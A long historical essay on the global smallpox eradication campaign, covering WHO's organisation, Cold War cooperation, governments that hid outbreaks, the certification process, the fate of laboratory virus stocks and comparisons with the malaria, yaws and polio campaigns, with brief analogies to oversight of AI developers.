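The World Health Assembly met in Minneapolis in May 1958, and the Soviet Union sent a delegation after nearly ten years of taking no part in WHO. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, began his proposal by quoting Thomas Jefferson, who had told Jenner that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but it still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because travellers kept bringing the virus from Afghanistan and Iran. Zhdanov argued that eradication would cost less than vaccinating for ever, and offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine. In his report, he predicted success within ten years, although the accompanying draft resolution allowed only four or five. The delegates asked WHO's director-general to study the idea first.

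The study estimated that 977 million people lived in endemic areas. Vaccinating them all at 10 cents each would cost US$97.7 million, but WHO planned to spend about US$157,000 on smallpox in 1959 and US$191,000 in 1960. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, nobody mentioned this gap before the unanimous 1959 vote. The operative part of the resolution set no deadline and did not ask countries to report cases or contain outbreaks.

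The American delegation said nothing in the debate. The United States was paying for much of WHO's malaria campaign, in which the Soviet Union had no role, and American officials thought the Soviets should support that campaign if they wanted to cooperate on health. The historian Erez Manela writes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the smallpox programme then existed largely on paper. It had one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for all the endemic countries. Soviet delegates complained about this every year. In 1961 Peru proposed funding smallpox work from WHO's regular budget but withdrew the proposal after the chairman pointed out that members had just committed three years of funds to malaria.

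Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian malaria specialist, was WHO's director-general from 1953 to 1973. He doubted that smallpox could be eradicated until poor countries had much stronger health services. The 1964 expert committee added to his doubts by implying that everyone would need vaccination, which would include tribes in the Amazon that had little or no contact with any government. He also feared that a second failure, after malaria, would damage WHO's credibility.

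Some governments went ahead anyway. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes pilot projects that India ran in one district of each state in 1960 and 1961, before launching a national programme in January 1962. Pakistan had launched its own two months earlier. Burma, which had good rural health services, was free of smallpox by 1966.

### Why the United States changed its mind

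By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was in trouble, and American health specialists were looking for a better target. James Watt, who ran the international office of the US Public Health Service, asked fellow members of a professional association which disease to eradicate. Several chose smallpox. One wrote that smallpox could "almost certainly" be eradicated, but that malaria could only "perhaps" be.

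President Lyndon Johnson had political reasons to support smallpox eradication. The war in Vietnam was harming America's reputation in poor countries, and eradication was a fairly cheap and uncontroversial way to show a commitment to international cooperation. The timing also helped, because WHO had made smallpox the theme of World Health Day in April 1965 and the United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year. On 18 May, while the World Health Assembly was meeting, Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975.

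The announcement promised no money, but people in other countries treated it as a commitment. The health minister of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) heard about it at the Assembly and raised it with American aid officials when he visited Washington. The aid agency and CDC then planned a joint campaign against measles and smallpox in western and central Africa.

Abroad, Johnson presented such programmes as a way to rise above the Cold War, while at home one official defended them as a way to fight communism, arguing that it thrived on disease and poverty. People who disagreed about the purpose of American foreign policy could therefore support the same campaign.

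The United States supported eradication, but in 1966 it still opposed the full smallpox budget that WHO's members narrowly approved. Senior WHO officials insisted that an American run the programme, and they chose Donald Henderson of CDC. According to Manela, they wanted the United States to lead and fund the work itself if it was so keen on eradication.

### Cooperation between rivals

Soviet officials were unhappy with this choice, because eradication had been their idea. Henderson was nervous about asking Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, for more vaccine when they met at the next Assembly. By Henderson's account, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had checked him out, thought him honest and would support him fully. Venediktov could officially promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but he explained that once a production quota was in place, factories would probably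 keep meeting it.

Henderson worked hard to keep this support. He regularly credited the Soviet Union with starting the programme, and he raised problems with the quality of its vaccine privately. His unit sent specimens from suspected patients to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow in alternate weeks. American and Soviet diplomats both pressed uncooperative health officials in endemic countries.

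Henderson later recalled only one failure in this cooperation. Campaign staff had adopted a phrase about the "final inch" from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, and a Soviet co-author insisted on leaving it out of the final report. According to Manela, WHO's archives show that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson remembered.

Manela argues that the cooperation lasted partly because political leaders paid it so little attention. Smallpox vaccination was of little use for pressuring other governments, unlike food aid, which Johnson had tried to use to influence India. Once the leaders had approved the programme, mid-level specialists with similar ideas about medicine could carry it out. WHO also gave them a neutral place to work, and could take credit that neither superpower would have given the other.

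### A small staff and many governments

WHO's smallpox unit in Geneva had ten people for most of the campaign, four of them secretaries. WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox worldwide, with at most six at headquarters and seven in its regional offices. They worked with more than 50 countries, whose campaigns at times involved as many as 150,000 workers.

WHO's usual way of working did not suit smallpox eradication. Its regional offices mostly waited for governments to ask for help with separate projects, and it rarely mattered to one country whether its neighbour had a tuberculosis programme. Eradicating smallpox required work in all the endemic countries at about the same time. But member states elected the regional directors, who were largely independent of WHO headquarters in Geneva. The African office served more countries than any other, and until the final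 checks on eradication it left smallpox to an adviser who had other duties.

A government's vote at the Assembly was also a poor guide to what it would do. In 1967, 80 percent of the delegates represented health ministries, which were often politically weak. Other departments decided how to spend the money, and few of their officials attended. WHO therefore had to reach a separate agreement with each country.

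These agreements set out what each side would do. Under its 1968 plan, Somalia would carry out a three-year vaccination campaign, check the results and develop a system for reporting cases. WHO would supply an adviser, vehicles, equipment and vaccine, and pay operating costs and travel allowances. Governments could also bargain. Argentina joined in March 1967 on condition that it could use its own liquid vaccine, which was cheaper than the freeze-dried vaccine WHO wanted. Brazil allowed only three medical officers and a statistician from WHO's regional office to join its campaign that year.

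In July 1967 WHO issued a handbook covering everything from diagnosis to the management of vehicles. WHO called it a draft and intended to publish revised editions, but its smallpox unit was too busy to write any. WHO encouraged staff to adapt the methods to local conditions but was stricter about results. The handbook set targets for vaccinators, but the final test was whether any smallpox remained.

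The unit spread new ideas through reports and meetings. It published smallpox figures every two or three weeks in WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record*, and twice a month it sent out field workers' reports and observations. Once or twice a year, senior staff from a group of endemic countries met to compare methods. Before each Assembly, Henderson briefed the American and Soviet delegations, which kept smallpox on the agenda. This let him shame countries that had made too little progress.

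Sometimes the staff had to break WHO's rules. A letter from Geneva to a field adviser was supposed to go through the regional office and WHO's representative in the country, and a reply usually took several months. When Uganda ran short of vaccine, a telex sent through the proper channels took eight or nine weeks. So field staff and headquarters began sending each other direct copies of important messages, and the Geneva unit tried to answer within 48 hours. WHO also required smallpox staff to spend at least a third of their time in the field, and supervisors read their daily diaries when necessary to check that they did.

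WHO's smallpox unit had a small headquarters staff, who spent 50 to 70 percent of their time travelling. Requests for more people failed, partly because member states wanted to limit the size of headquarters. WHO's historians believe that eradication would almost certainly have come sooner if the unit had had more time for field research, demonstrations of containment and visits to donors.

### Governments that hid smallpox

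Public reporting helped WHO pressure slow governments, but it also gave them a reason to hide cases. Cholera returned to south-western Asia in the mid-1960s, and the measures against it included import bans and cordons around infected areas. Some governments responded by hiding cholera cases, and later did the same with smallpox.

WHO tried to reduce the drawbacks of reporting smallpox honestly. When better surveillance increased a country's reported cases, it congratulated the government. It encouraged rewards for people who reported cases, partly to show health workers that their superiors wanted to hear about them. It also asked governments to investigate rumours of smallpox from travellers and foreign officials.

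WHO could do little when a government refused to be open, as Iran's did. Smallpox began spreading there in late 1970, seven years after the country had eliminated it. The government was preparing to celebrate the 2,500th anniversary of the Persian Empire in October 1971, with guests from more than 100 countries. WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, reports that WHO heard through CDC of 46 cases in the city of Tabriz and asked Iran about them in January 1971. A month later Iran admitted to nine cases in the whole country.

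In November the head of the US Public Health Service told WHO that there were reliable reports of smallpox in two other Iranian cities, and that the United States would require vaccination certificates from travellers from Iran until the matter was settled. Iran then acknowledged 20 more cases, but said there had been none since early October. By the end of March 1972, Iraq, Syria and Yugoslavia had reported smallpox, and West Germany had found it in a man who had come from Yugoslavia.

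Iran officially reported 31 cases in all. When Henderson visited in August 1972, he found that hospitals had treated more than 2,000 patients, and estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 people had probably caught the disease. The American travel rule seems to have produced one partial admission, but the epidemic became impossible to hide mainly because of the outbreaks in other countries.

WHO had more success in Somalia, but only after a long delay. By early 1976 Somalia had reported that 38 cases had been imported in less than four years and that only four other people had caught the disease from them. Henderson's unit found this hard to believe. It had dates for 30 of the cases, and Somalia claimed to have detected 20 of those within three days of the rash appearing, a stage at which even experienced doctors struggle to recognise smallpox. In February 1976 Henderson warned that the disease might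 become endemic there. But WHO's staff were busy in Ethiopia, and nobody from headquarters or the regional office went to check.

Smallpox became endemic in Somalia that year. According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, Somali health workers hoped to contain it quietly, and WHO's adviser in the country knew about it. Somalia had long criticised Ethiopia's smallpox programme, and its officials did not want Somalia to be the last infected country. At the end of August, Henderson wrote that WHO might soon announce the world's last case. Having the outbreak come to light after that would have been even more embarrassing. In mid-September Somali staff took specimens from two patients and sent them to WHO.

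The concealment continued even then. The first five patients said they had caught smallpox in Ethiopia, so health workers there searched the area for six months, using helicopters and a plane, and found nothing. The hospital in Mogadishu put smallpox patients in two sections and reported the cases in only one. Somalia registered 34 hospital cases for 1976, but the unofficial register, which WHO did not see until 1978, listed more than 500. The Lasker Foundation is therefore wrong to describe the containment of this outbreak as rapid and thorough.

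In November WHO offered US$350,000 for a search of southern Somalia. The health minister asked for US$2 million, more than WHO had for smallpox at the time, and did not allow the search. In December Ivan Ladnyi, a WHO assistant director-general, went to Somalia and got permission for WHO staff to visit the hospital and investigate cases throughout the capital. In January 1977 Halfdan Mahler, who had succeeded Candau as director-general, met privately with the Somali member of WHO's Executive Board, who agreed to a national search for the original US$350,000 and to six more WHO epidemiologists. The search in March revealed the epidemic, and in May the government declared an emergency and gave the campaign its full support.

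Embarrassment had opposite effects in different countries. It pushed South Africa into a vaccination campaign in 1970, but in Somalia it first led officials to hide the disease. One likely reason is that governments had little to fear from hiding cases when outsiders could not check their reports. A system for reporting AI incidents could have the same weakness if honest reports hurt the developers who make them and nobody can detect what other developers omit.

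### Countries outside WHO

Some countries did not belong to WHO when its members voted for eradication. In 1966 these included China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. WHO had no official communication with their governments until the 1970s. It believed that none of them had endemic smallpox but could not confirm this until they joined.

Southern Africa was a more immediate problem. South Africa had stopped taking part in WHO, and colonial powers represented Angola, Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). All of these except Angola had endemic smallpox in 1967. WHO's historians write that communication with them was difficult or impossible until the 1970s, although Henderson exchanged letters with South Africa's health authorities in 1970. Mozambique was free of endemic smallpox after 1969, Southern Rhodesia after 1970 and South Africa after 1971. All three therefore stopped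 the disease with much less contact with WHO than most endemic countries had.

Rebel areas were also outside the control of any WHO member. During the civil war in Sudan, government health workers could not find out what was happening in much of the rural south. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* records that WHO received reports from revolutionary groups there that they knew of no smallpox.

WHO's historians say that participation became universal in practice only several years after 1967. WHO did not have good enough communication with every country to certify eradication until 1979. China and the Horn of Africa were the last to provide the detailed information it needed, according to *The Completion of Global Certification*. Eradication therefore required every country to be free of the disease and eventually to let others confirm it, but not to join WHO or follow its plan.

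### Who deserves the credit

Henderson and Isao Arita, who succeeded him as head of the smallpox unit, helped write WHO's official history. Most of it covers the years after 1967 and the work of WHO's staff. In his own book, Henderson wrote that the programme struggled until Johnson backed it. Arita judged the earlier years less harshly, calling them a preparatory phase. The two men also disagreed about Candau. Henderson remembered him working behind the scenes to derail the programme, while Arita described him defending it before WHO's Executive Board in 1966.

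Manela gives more credit to the superpowers, arguing that the programme could hardly have begun without American money, Soviet vaccine and political support from both countries. This seems right about the start of the campaign, when few endemic countries made good vaccine and the United States paid for most of the outside help in western and central Africa. It is less convincing about the end, when endemic countries were making much of their own vaccine and Sweden provided much of the cash for India and Bangladesh.

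Bhattacharya and Campani object that WHO and CDC have both centred their accounts of eradication on their own staff. They argue that projects between 1958 and 1967 produced the data, agreements and administrative structures that made the later campaign possible. They also cite Bhattacharya's earlier research, which found that India's central and state governments kept firm control of pilot studies, vaccination and searches. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, an article about the campaign in Bhutan, questions the claim that methods from western Africa led to success in South Asia. Successful pilot projects were under way in India at the same time, so it is hard to show that one campaign's methods came from the other.

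Some of the evidence for the earlier work is mixed. Peru was free of endemic smallpox by 1955 and Venezuela by 1956, but both began under a 1950 regional programme, so their success is weak evidence for the effect of the 1959 global decision. Smallpox later returned to Peru from Brazil and remained endemic there until 1966. Bhattacharya and Campani also count Iran and Iraq among the countries largely free of smallpox by 1967, but Iran's hidden epidemic began only three years later.

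The number of endemic countries and territories nearly halved between 1959 and early 1967. WHO's global programme had only five people working full-time on smallpox, so it can have contributed little to this decline. Most of the credit must go to national governments and, in the Americas, to WHO's regional office. But mass vaccination had not worked well enough in India, Pakistan or Indonesia. WHO's staff probably made the most difference in countries like these after 1967, by testing vaccine, spreading better methods and pressing governments to look for cases. National workers did most of the work, and their governments paid most of the cost.

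Bhattacharya and Campani conclude that WHO had to negotiate every major change with the governments concerned. WHO's historians likewise reject the popular belief that the campaign was generously funded and run like a military operation, although Bhattacharya and Campani accuse the official history of describing one in which experts imposed their ideas from above.

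## How the end of smallpox was proved and what happened to the virus

Health workers found no natural case of smallpox after October 1977, but this alone did not allow any country to stop vaccinating. Each health ministry depended on what other countries reported, and officials everywhere knew that reporting was poor and that some governments had hidden cases. Vaccination was also one of the oldest public health measures, as *Lessons and Benefits* points out, and the people responsible for it were reluctant to give it up. WHO could not settle the matter by announcing success, because it had an obvious interest in the result. It needed evidence that would persuade sceptics, and its system for providing that evidence became known as certification.

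### Two years without a case

*The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's official history, traces the method to earlier campaigns against malaria and the mosquito that spreads yellow fever. In those campaigns, WHO and its regional office in the Americas learned that a visiting team could not establish by itself that a country was free of a disease, because nobody can examine a whole population. The team had to start from the country's own records and then check their quality in the field.

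In 1962 WHO's director-general suggested that a country could consider smallpox eradicated if it had no cases for three years after a satisfactory vaccination programme. In 1967 a WHO scientific group dropped the reference to vaccination and required at least two years without a known case, with health workers searching actively enough to find one.

The group chose two years without much discussion, but the period turned out to be fairly safe. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, outbreaks were discovered 10 to 34 weeks after staff thought they had stopped transmission, well within the two years.

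Malawi came closer to breaking the rule. It reported its last case in December 1969. According to *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, a WHO epidemiologist later found 48 people in a remote southern area who had caught smallpox up to 14 months after that. Another team then found a scarred girl who said she had fallen ill in September 1972. The scientists who reviewed the evidence in 1978 decided that villagers' dates were unreliable and that the outbreak had died out in 1971. If the girl was right, smallpox had gone unreported in Malawi for more than two years, but the country had still been free of the disease for more than five years by the time of the review.

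### Searches, scars and a reward

Each country where smallpox had recently been endemic wrote a detailed account of its reporting network, its searches and every suspected case. Many governments wanted to move their staff to other diseases once smallpox had gone, so WHO had to persuade them to keep searching. It often paid for petrol, vehicle repairs and living expenses. The last countries to stop the disease searched every house several times. Elsewhere, teams usually tried to search communities that together held at least 20 to 25 percent of the population. Separate staff went back to a random sample of places to check the searchers' work.

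Searchers could also find evidence of outbreaks that had already ended, because about 70 percent of people who survived the severe Asian form of smallpox had permanent facial scars. Teams examined children for scars from infections more recent than the last reported case. In western Africa they included everyone up to the age of 15. Some of the older children had lived through the last epidemics and should have had scars, so a team that found none had probably not looked carefully.

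Scars were of little use where smallpox had been mild. In Somalia, only 7 percent of patients had clear facial scars a year after recovery. Teams in such places collected samples from people with chickenpox, which health workers often confused with mild smallpox. Teams that could find chickenpox all over a country would probably have found smallpox too. In 1978 and 1979, laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested about 8,900 samples from around the world and found no smallpox virus.

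In 1978 WHO also offered US$1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case that had spread from another person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the money. Supervisors could also ask villagers how much they would get for reporting a case. Rewards had changed several times, so the answer showed how recently anyone had told the villagers about them.

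### Commissions free to go anywhere

Once WHO thought a country was ready, it sent a commission of independent scientists. The first commission, which visited South America in August 1973, did a poor job. Brazil was the main country under examination, but its government insisted that a Brazilian health official chair the commission. The members reviewed the records superficially, then advised the whole continent to go on vaccinating as before, which would have sacrificed much of the benefit of eradication.

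WHO did better in Indonesia in 1974, when it asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members because these neighbours would be in most danger if Indonesia still had smallpox. Both countries' members arrived with strong doubts. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and another thought the disease was almost certainly spreading in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's smallpox staff welcomed their doubts, since other countries would be more likely to believe people who had begun as sceptics.

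Indonesian health workers had already collected written declarations from the chiefs of tens of thousands of villages, who said they had searched and found no smallpox. Julie Sulianti Saroso, the senior official in charge of disease control, then invited the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries" it wished. Indonesia kept this promise, and most countries that later commissions visited followed its example.

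Later commissions rarely included anyone from the country being examined. Members spent two or three days studying the country's report, then split into teams of one or two and travelled for one to three weeks. They chose the areas with the weakest records or the highest risk, and decided each day which villages and clinics to visit. They had to judge whether local health workers would have noticed smallpox if it had spread during the previous two years. A commission could declare itself satisfied or list further measures that would satisfy it. Listing measures probably made it easier to withhold approval, because members did not have to accuse a government of lying.

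Between 1973 and 1979, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. The 76 experts who served on them came from 48 countries, which meant many governments could hear about the evidence from a scientist they already trusted.

### Countries with limited access

Early in 1978 WHO set up a global commission, chaired by the Australian virologist Frank Fenner, to judge the evidence that smallpox had ended worldwide. It eventually had 22 members from 20 countries. Seventy-nine countries had to provide special evidence, including the 63 that received visiting commissions. For most of the others, the global commission accepted a signed statement that there had been no smallpox for at least two years.

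Politics made it hard to send a formal commission to South Africa, Namibia or Southern Rhodesia, none of which had a seat at the World Health Assembly. WHO instead sent individual experts whom the authorities would accept. Fenner spent a month in South Africa and Namibia early in 1978 and travelled more than 3,000 kilometres by road. South Africa's report was late, and WHO had to send a cable and two more visitors to get it. The global commission still waited for laboratory results from about 100 chickenpox patients before it certified the country in April 1979.

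Two members of the global commission had to cancel a visit to Iran in November 1978 because of growing unrest before the revolution. The commission relied instead on written reports, including a confidential one in which the government described 1,996 cases from the epidemic of 1970–72, nearly all of which it had hidden at the time. Iraq did not want to discuss its own part in that epidemic, so the commission that visited asked only whether the country had been free of smallpox for the past two years. WHO thus got the evidence it needed about the current situation without requiring either country to admit publicly to its part in the epidemic.

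The evidence was thinnest for Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia). WHO staff wrote the country's report from files in Manila, but they needed a government to endorse it. The United Nations still recognised the government that had lost power in January 1979, so WHO could not officially approach the one running the country. Staff gave the report to a doctor from Phnom Penh who was attending a Red Cross meeting in Geneva, and the health minister in Phnom Penh endorsed it in October. His signature can't have added much to the evidence. The absence of reported cases since 1959 and the neighbouring countries' years without smallpox were more persuasive.

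The global commission certified the last two countries, Democratic Kampuchea and China, as free of smallpox on 9 December 1979. Five years later, China told WHO that variolation had caused outbreaks in the mid-1960s, after the country had supposedly eliminated the disease. The commission had missed these outbreaks, but they had ended long before the two years without cases that certification required.

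### The end of vaccination

*Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the official history, records how many countries were still vaccinating the general public:

| End of year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 141 |
| 1977 | 133 |
| 1979 | 103 |
| 1980 | 52 |
| 1981 | 7 |
| 1983 | 2 |

Thirty countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox in the two years after the last natural case, and 96 stopped in the two years after certification. The delay was partly deliberate, because the visiting commissions had advised formerly endemic countries to continue until the whole world was free of the disease. Albania and France were the last to stop, in 1984. At the start of 1980, 23 countries still required travellers to carry a smallpox vaccination certificate, and by 1982 none officially did.

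Countries that had already eliminated smallpox no longer had to pay for protection every year. The precautions that replaced routine vaccination were very cheap. WHO kept enough vaccine for about 300 million people, and storing and testing it cost US$24,000 a year.

WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes a five-year programme to calm fears that smallpox might return. Between 1980 and 1986 WHO headquarters investigated 131 rumours of the disease, and all were false. Most of the patients had chickenpox, measles or another skin disease, and 42 of the reports were mistakes in the news media. Some health officials had wanted to start vaccinating again whenever anyone reported a suspected case. WHO advised them to wait until an experienced doctor and a laboratory had both found signs of smallpox.

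Many armed forces continued to vaccinate. *Post-Eradication Operations* finds no scientific reason for this and attributes it to political considerations, which WHO could do little about. In several countries, newly vaccinated recruits infected people at home with the vaccine virus. Governments evidently trusted certification enough to stop vaccinating civilians, but some may still have feared a deliberate attack.

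Ending vaccination also left most people born since about 1980 without immunity, and protection has faded in many older people. If smallpox returned, health workers could no longer count on widespread immunity to make up for careless containment.

Smallpox vaccination had also given some protection against mpox, a related and usually milder disease that people can catch from animals. The global commission expected mpox cases to increase somewhat as immunity faded. A special search in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) found 84 cases in 1983, and in 1986 WHO's advisers decided that mpox was not a serious public health problem and recommended phasing out surveillance of it. Since 2022, countries have confirmed more than 100,000 cases. Fading immunity is probably one reason, though the way mpox spreads has also changed.

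### Birmingham and the laboratory stocks

After 1977 the only known smallpox virus was in laboratories. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with the disease. She died in September, and her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory and had served on the commissions for Afghanistan and Pakistan, took his own life during the outbreak. Investigators never established beyond dispute how the virus had reached Parker.

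The global commission treated the outbreak like an imported case in a country that had long been free of smallpox, so it did not delay certification. This was reasonable because the virus spread to only one other person. But a laboratory had caused a death ten months after the disease had disappeared from nature, and other laboratories still held the virus.

WHO had already begun asking laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres. The number of laboratories holding the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to seven by December 1979 and four by the end of 1981. WHO had no power to enforce its request, but the Birmingham outbreak gave them a strong reason to comply.

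When Fenner asked South Africa to give up its smallpox virus in 1978, it refused. Its officials feared that the country's political isolation would make it hard to diagnose a suspected case without their own stock. The British virologist Keith Dumbell later gave them harmless material to use for diagnosis instead, and in December 1983 he watched them destroy the virus. Since then there have been only two official stocks, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, which Russia moved to a laboratory in Siberia in 1994.

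WHO learned where the stocks were mainly by asking governments and laboratories. Some experts had wanted the definition of eradication to include the destruction of all stocks, but WHO defined it as the end of illness because nobody could check every freezer in every country. As late as 2014, workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington.

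### Why the virus still exists

In March 1986 WHO's advisers recommended destroying the remaining virus because they saw no further need for research on it. WHO later set a deadline of the end of 1993, then postponed it after scientists objected. In 1996 the World Health Assembly chose June 1999, but in 1999 it let the two laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. *Variola Virus* (Thomas, 2001), an article in an Australian military medical journal, called destruction "imminent". Then letters containing anthrax were sent to politicians and journalists in the United States, and fear of biological attacks grew. In 2002 the Assembly let research continue without a new deadline. It reviewed the question in 2011 and 2014 but did not agree on a date.

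Supporters of destruction argue that any stock could escape, as the Birmingham case showed, or fall into the wrong hands. Supporters of keeping the virus want to test new vaccines and drugs against it, and they doubt that destroying the official stocks would eliminate every hidden one. Their research has had some success, and WHO says that safer vaccines and specific treatments for smallpox now exist. However, each new product weakens the argument that scientists still need the virus.

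Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology* argues that smallpox could in future come from places other than the two secure laboratories that hold the official stocks, because more people are gaining access to advanced biological methods. Destroying those stocks would then remove only part of the danger. The article, whose writers include members of a US National Academies committee on smallpox, recommends better vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance whether or not governments destroy the virus.

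Both laboratories still have their stocks. WHO inspects them, oversees the research it permits and keeps an emergency supply of vaccine.

### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union proposed eradication, donated more vaccine than any other country and held one of the two official stocks of the virus. There is strong evidence that it was also developing smallpox as a weapon. The most detailed account comes from Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992 and had been second in command of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the Soviet military stored tonnes of smallpox virus, and that its leaders took more interest in the weapon after 1980 because other countries had stopped vaccinating.

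Alibek also claimed that Soviet specialists who went to India to help with eradication brought back virus for the weapons programme. Outsiders have never confirmed this claim or his figures for the stockpile, but there is independent evidence of the wider programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had continued to develop biological weapons after promising to stop.

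In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three of them died. Soviet health workers contained the outbreak quickly, but their government did not tell WHO. The first patient had been on a research ship that sailed near an island where the military tested biological weapons. The official Soviet investigation, which American researchers published in 2002, suggested that she had caught the disease during a stop on shore. But Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister who had attended the final meeting of the global commission in December 1979, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a weapons test had caused the outbreak.

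Certification could hardly have uncovered any of this. The Soviet Union was not one of the 79 countries that had to provide special evidence, so it only had to sign a statement that it had been free of smallpox for two years, which was probably true. WHO inspectors later visited the Moscow laboratory to check its safety, but they had no authority to look for the virus at military sites.

The commissions were still correct that people had stopped catching smallpox from each other, which was the question they had set out to answer. An outbreak leaves scars, and witnesses with no reason to hide it can report it. But a government can keep a secret stock of the virus for years without making anyone ill, so searching for patients reveals nothing about its plans. Inspectors of AI developers could face the same problem if they tested only the models a company chose to show them. They might correctly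 find those models safe but miss a dangerous one that the company was using in secret.

A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, prohibited the Soviet programme from 1975 onward. The Soviet government was one of three responsible for administering the treaty, which did not provide for routine inspections.

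## What other global campaigns show about why this one succeeded

The smallpox campaign had a good vaccine, a disease that almost anyone could recognise, support from both superpowers and some luck. Because it had all of these, its history alone cannot show which ones it needed. Other campaigns had only some of them, so they provide a rough test.

Henderson, in *Eradication*, counts the smallpox campaign as the fifth attempt to eradicate a disease. Two of the four earlier campaigns, against hookworm and yellow fever, failed early in the twentieth century. According to Klepac and colleagues, hookworm treatment reduced the number of worms in a patient but didn't cure the infection, and yellow fever turned out to live in monkeys as well as people. The other two, against malaria and yaws, began in the 1950s, and smallpox staff learned from both.

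### Malaria

WHO's malaria campaign ran from 1955 to 1969 and had the money that the smallpox campaign lacked. By Henderson's account, it accounted for more than a third of WHO's total spending, employed 500 WHO staff and received nearly US$1 billion from the United States. WHO received US$79,500 in cash donations for smallpox in the first seven years of the Intensified Programme.

The malaria campaign relied mainly on the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person, and many rest on indoor walls after biting someone. Crews sprayed these walls with DDT, which kept killing mosquitoes for months. If enough mosquitoes died before they could bite again, the parasite would stop spreading.

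But a few mosquitoes could survive DDT, and they passed this resistance to their offspring. The parasite also became resistant to drugs. According to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, fear of resistance was one of the main reasons WHO started the campaign when it did, while the insecticide still worked. Klepac and colleagues consider resistance the primary cause of the campaign's failure. Smallpox vaccinators never had this problem, because the virus did not evolve a way around the vaccine in 180 years.

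The campaign's administration was also rigid. Its director in each country reported to the head of government and ran a separate malaria service with its own staff and pay scales. A manual prescribed the same job descriptions everywhere and even listed which charts to hang on office walls. Planners believed they already had the technology they needed, so they effectively stopped research when the campaign began.

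The smallpox campaign could not afford a separate service, so it worked through ordinary health staff, teachers and village elders. Senior WHO officials opposed research on smallpox too, but Henderson's unit encouraged it anyway. Field studies showed that the disease did not spread as the textbooks described, and that the vaccine protected for much longer than doctors had thought, so revaccination mattered less. Henderson thinks eradication would have been very unlikely without this research.

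He ran the smallpox campaign, so he had some reason to emphasize the contrast. Resistance would probably have defeated the malaria campaign even with flexible managers, though research might have revealed the problem sooner.

The malaria eradication campaign was not really global either. Critics at the time complained that the plan left out most of Africa, and malaria was already declining in most of the countries that eliminated it. A campaign cannot eradicate a disease unless it seriously attempts the hardest places. Henderson argues that large pilot projects in such places would have shown that neither malaria nor yaws could be eradicated with the tools available, and that WHO would then not have started either campaign.

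### Yaws

Yaws is a disfiguring bacterial disease of the skin and bones that spreads by touch. A single injection of long-acting penicillin cures it. Beginning in the mid-1950s, health workers in 46 countries examined about 160 million people and treated 50 million of them.

Workers in the yaws campaign looked for people with sores, but for the first ten years nobody checked systematically whether the disease was still spreading. When researchers later tested blood samples, they found that infections without symptoms were far more common than anyone had realised. People with these infections could develop sores later and infect others. The campaign reduced the number of cases by about 95 percent, but it ended with the disease still present in parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas. WHO now hopes to eradicate yaws by 2030.

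The yaws campaign had a treatment at least as effective for patients as smallpox vaccine was for healthy people. It failed because health workers could not tell who needed treatment, and for ten years they did not know they were missing people.

### Polio

The World Health Assembly decided in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. At the time, the virus paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly young children, and was endemic in 125 countries. The campaign has eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus, and the third, type 1, is endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. But the campaign is 26 years past its deadline, and by 2018 it had spent US$16.5 billion, many times the cost of eradicating smallpox even after adjusting for inflation.

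Most infections are invisible. Only about one in 200 causes paralysis, and most cause no symptoms at all. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of paralysing someone, the chance that an outbreak of n infections paralyses nobody is

(199/200)ⁿ.

The chance that 100 polio infections will paralyse nobody is about 61 percent, so health workers who look for paralysed children will miss most outbreaks of that size. In a smallpox outbreak of 100 people, all 100 would have had a rash. In Sudan, polio reappeared in 2004, more than three years after the last reported case. Miller and colleagues report that laboratory studies then found that one type of the virus had been spreading undetected for more than three years and another for nearly five, although Sudan's surveillance had met the official standards. Testing sewage now helps to find the virus where nobody is paralysed.

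The usual vaccine is also harder to use than smallpox vaccine. The drops of weakened live virus are cheap and easy to give, but they must be kept cold. Each child needs several doses, and more where other gut infections interfere with the vaccine. Pakistan ran four national campaigns in the first nine months of 2026, each aimed at the same 45 million children.

The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to other people, which often helps by immunising some children whom vaccinators missed. But where few people are immune, the virus can keep spreading long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. In recent years, this vaccine-derived virus has caused many more cases than wild virus. *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?* argues that planners learned the wrong lesson from smallpox when they relied on one live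 vaccine everywhere. An injected vaccine made from killed virus cannot cause these outbreaks, but it costs more, requires trained staff and does not spread from child to child.

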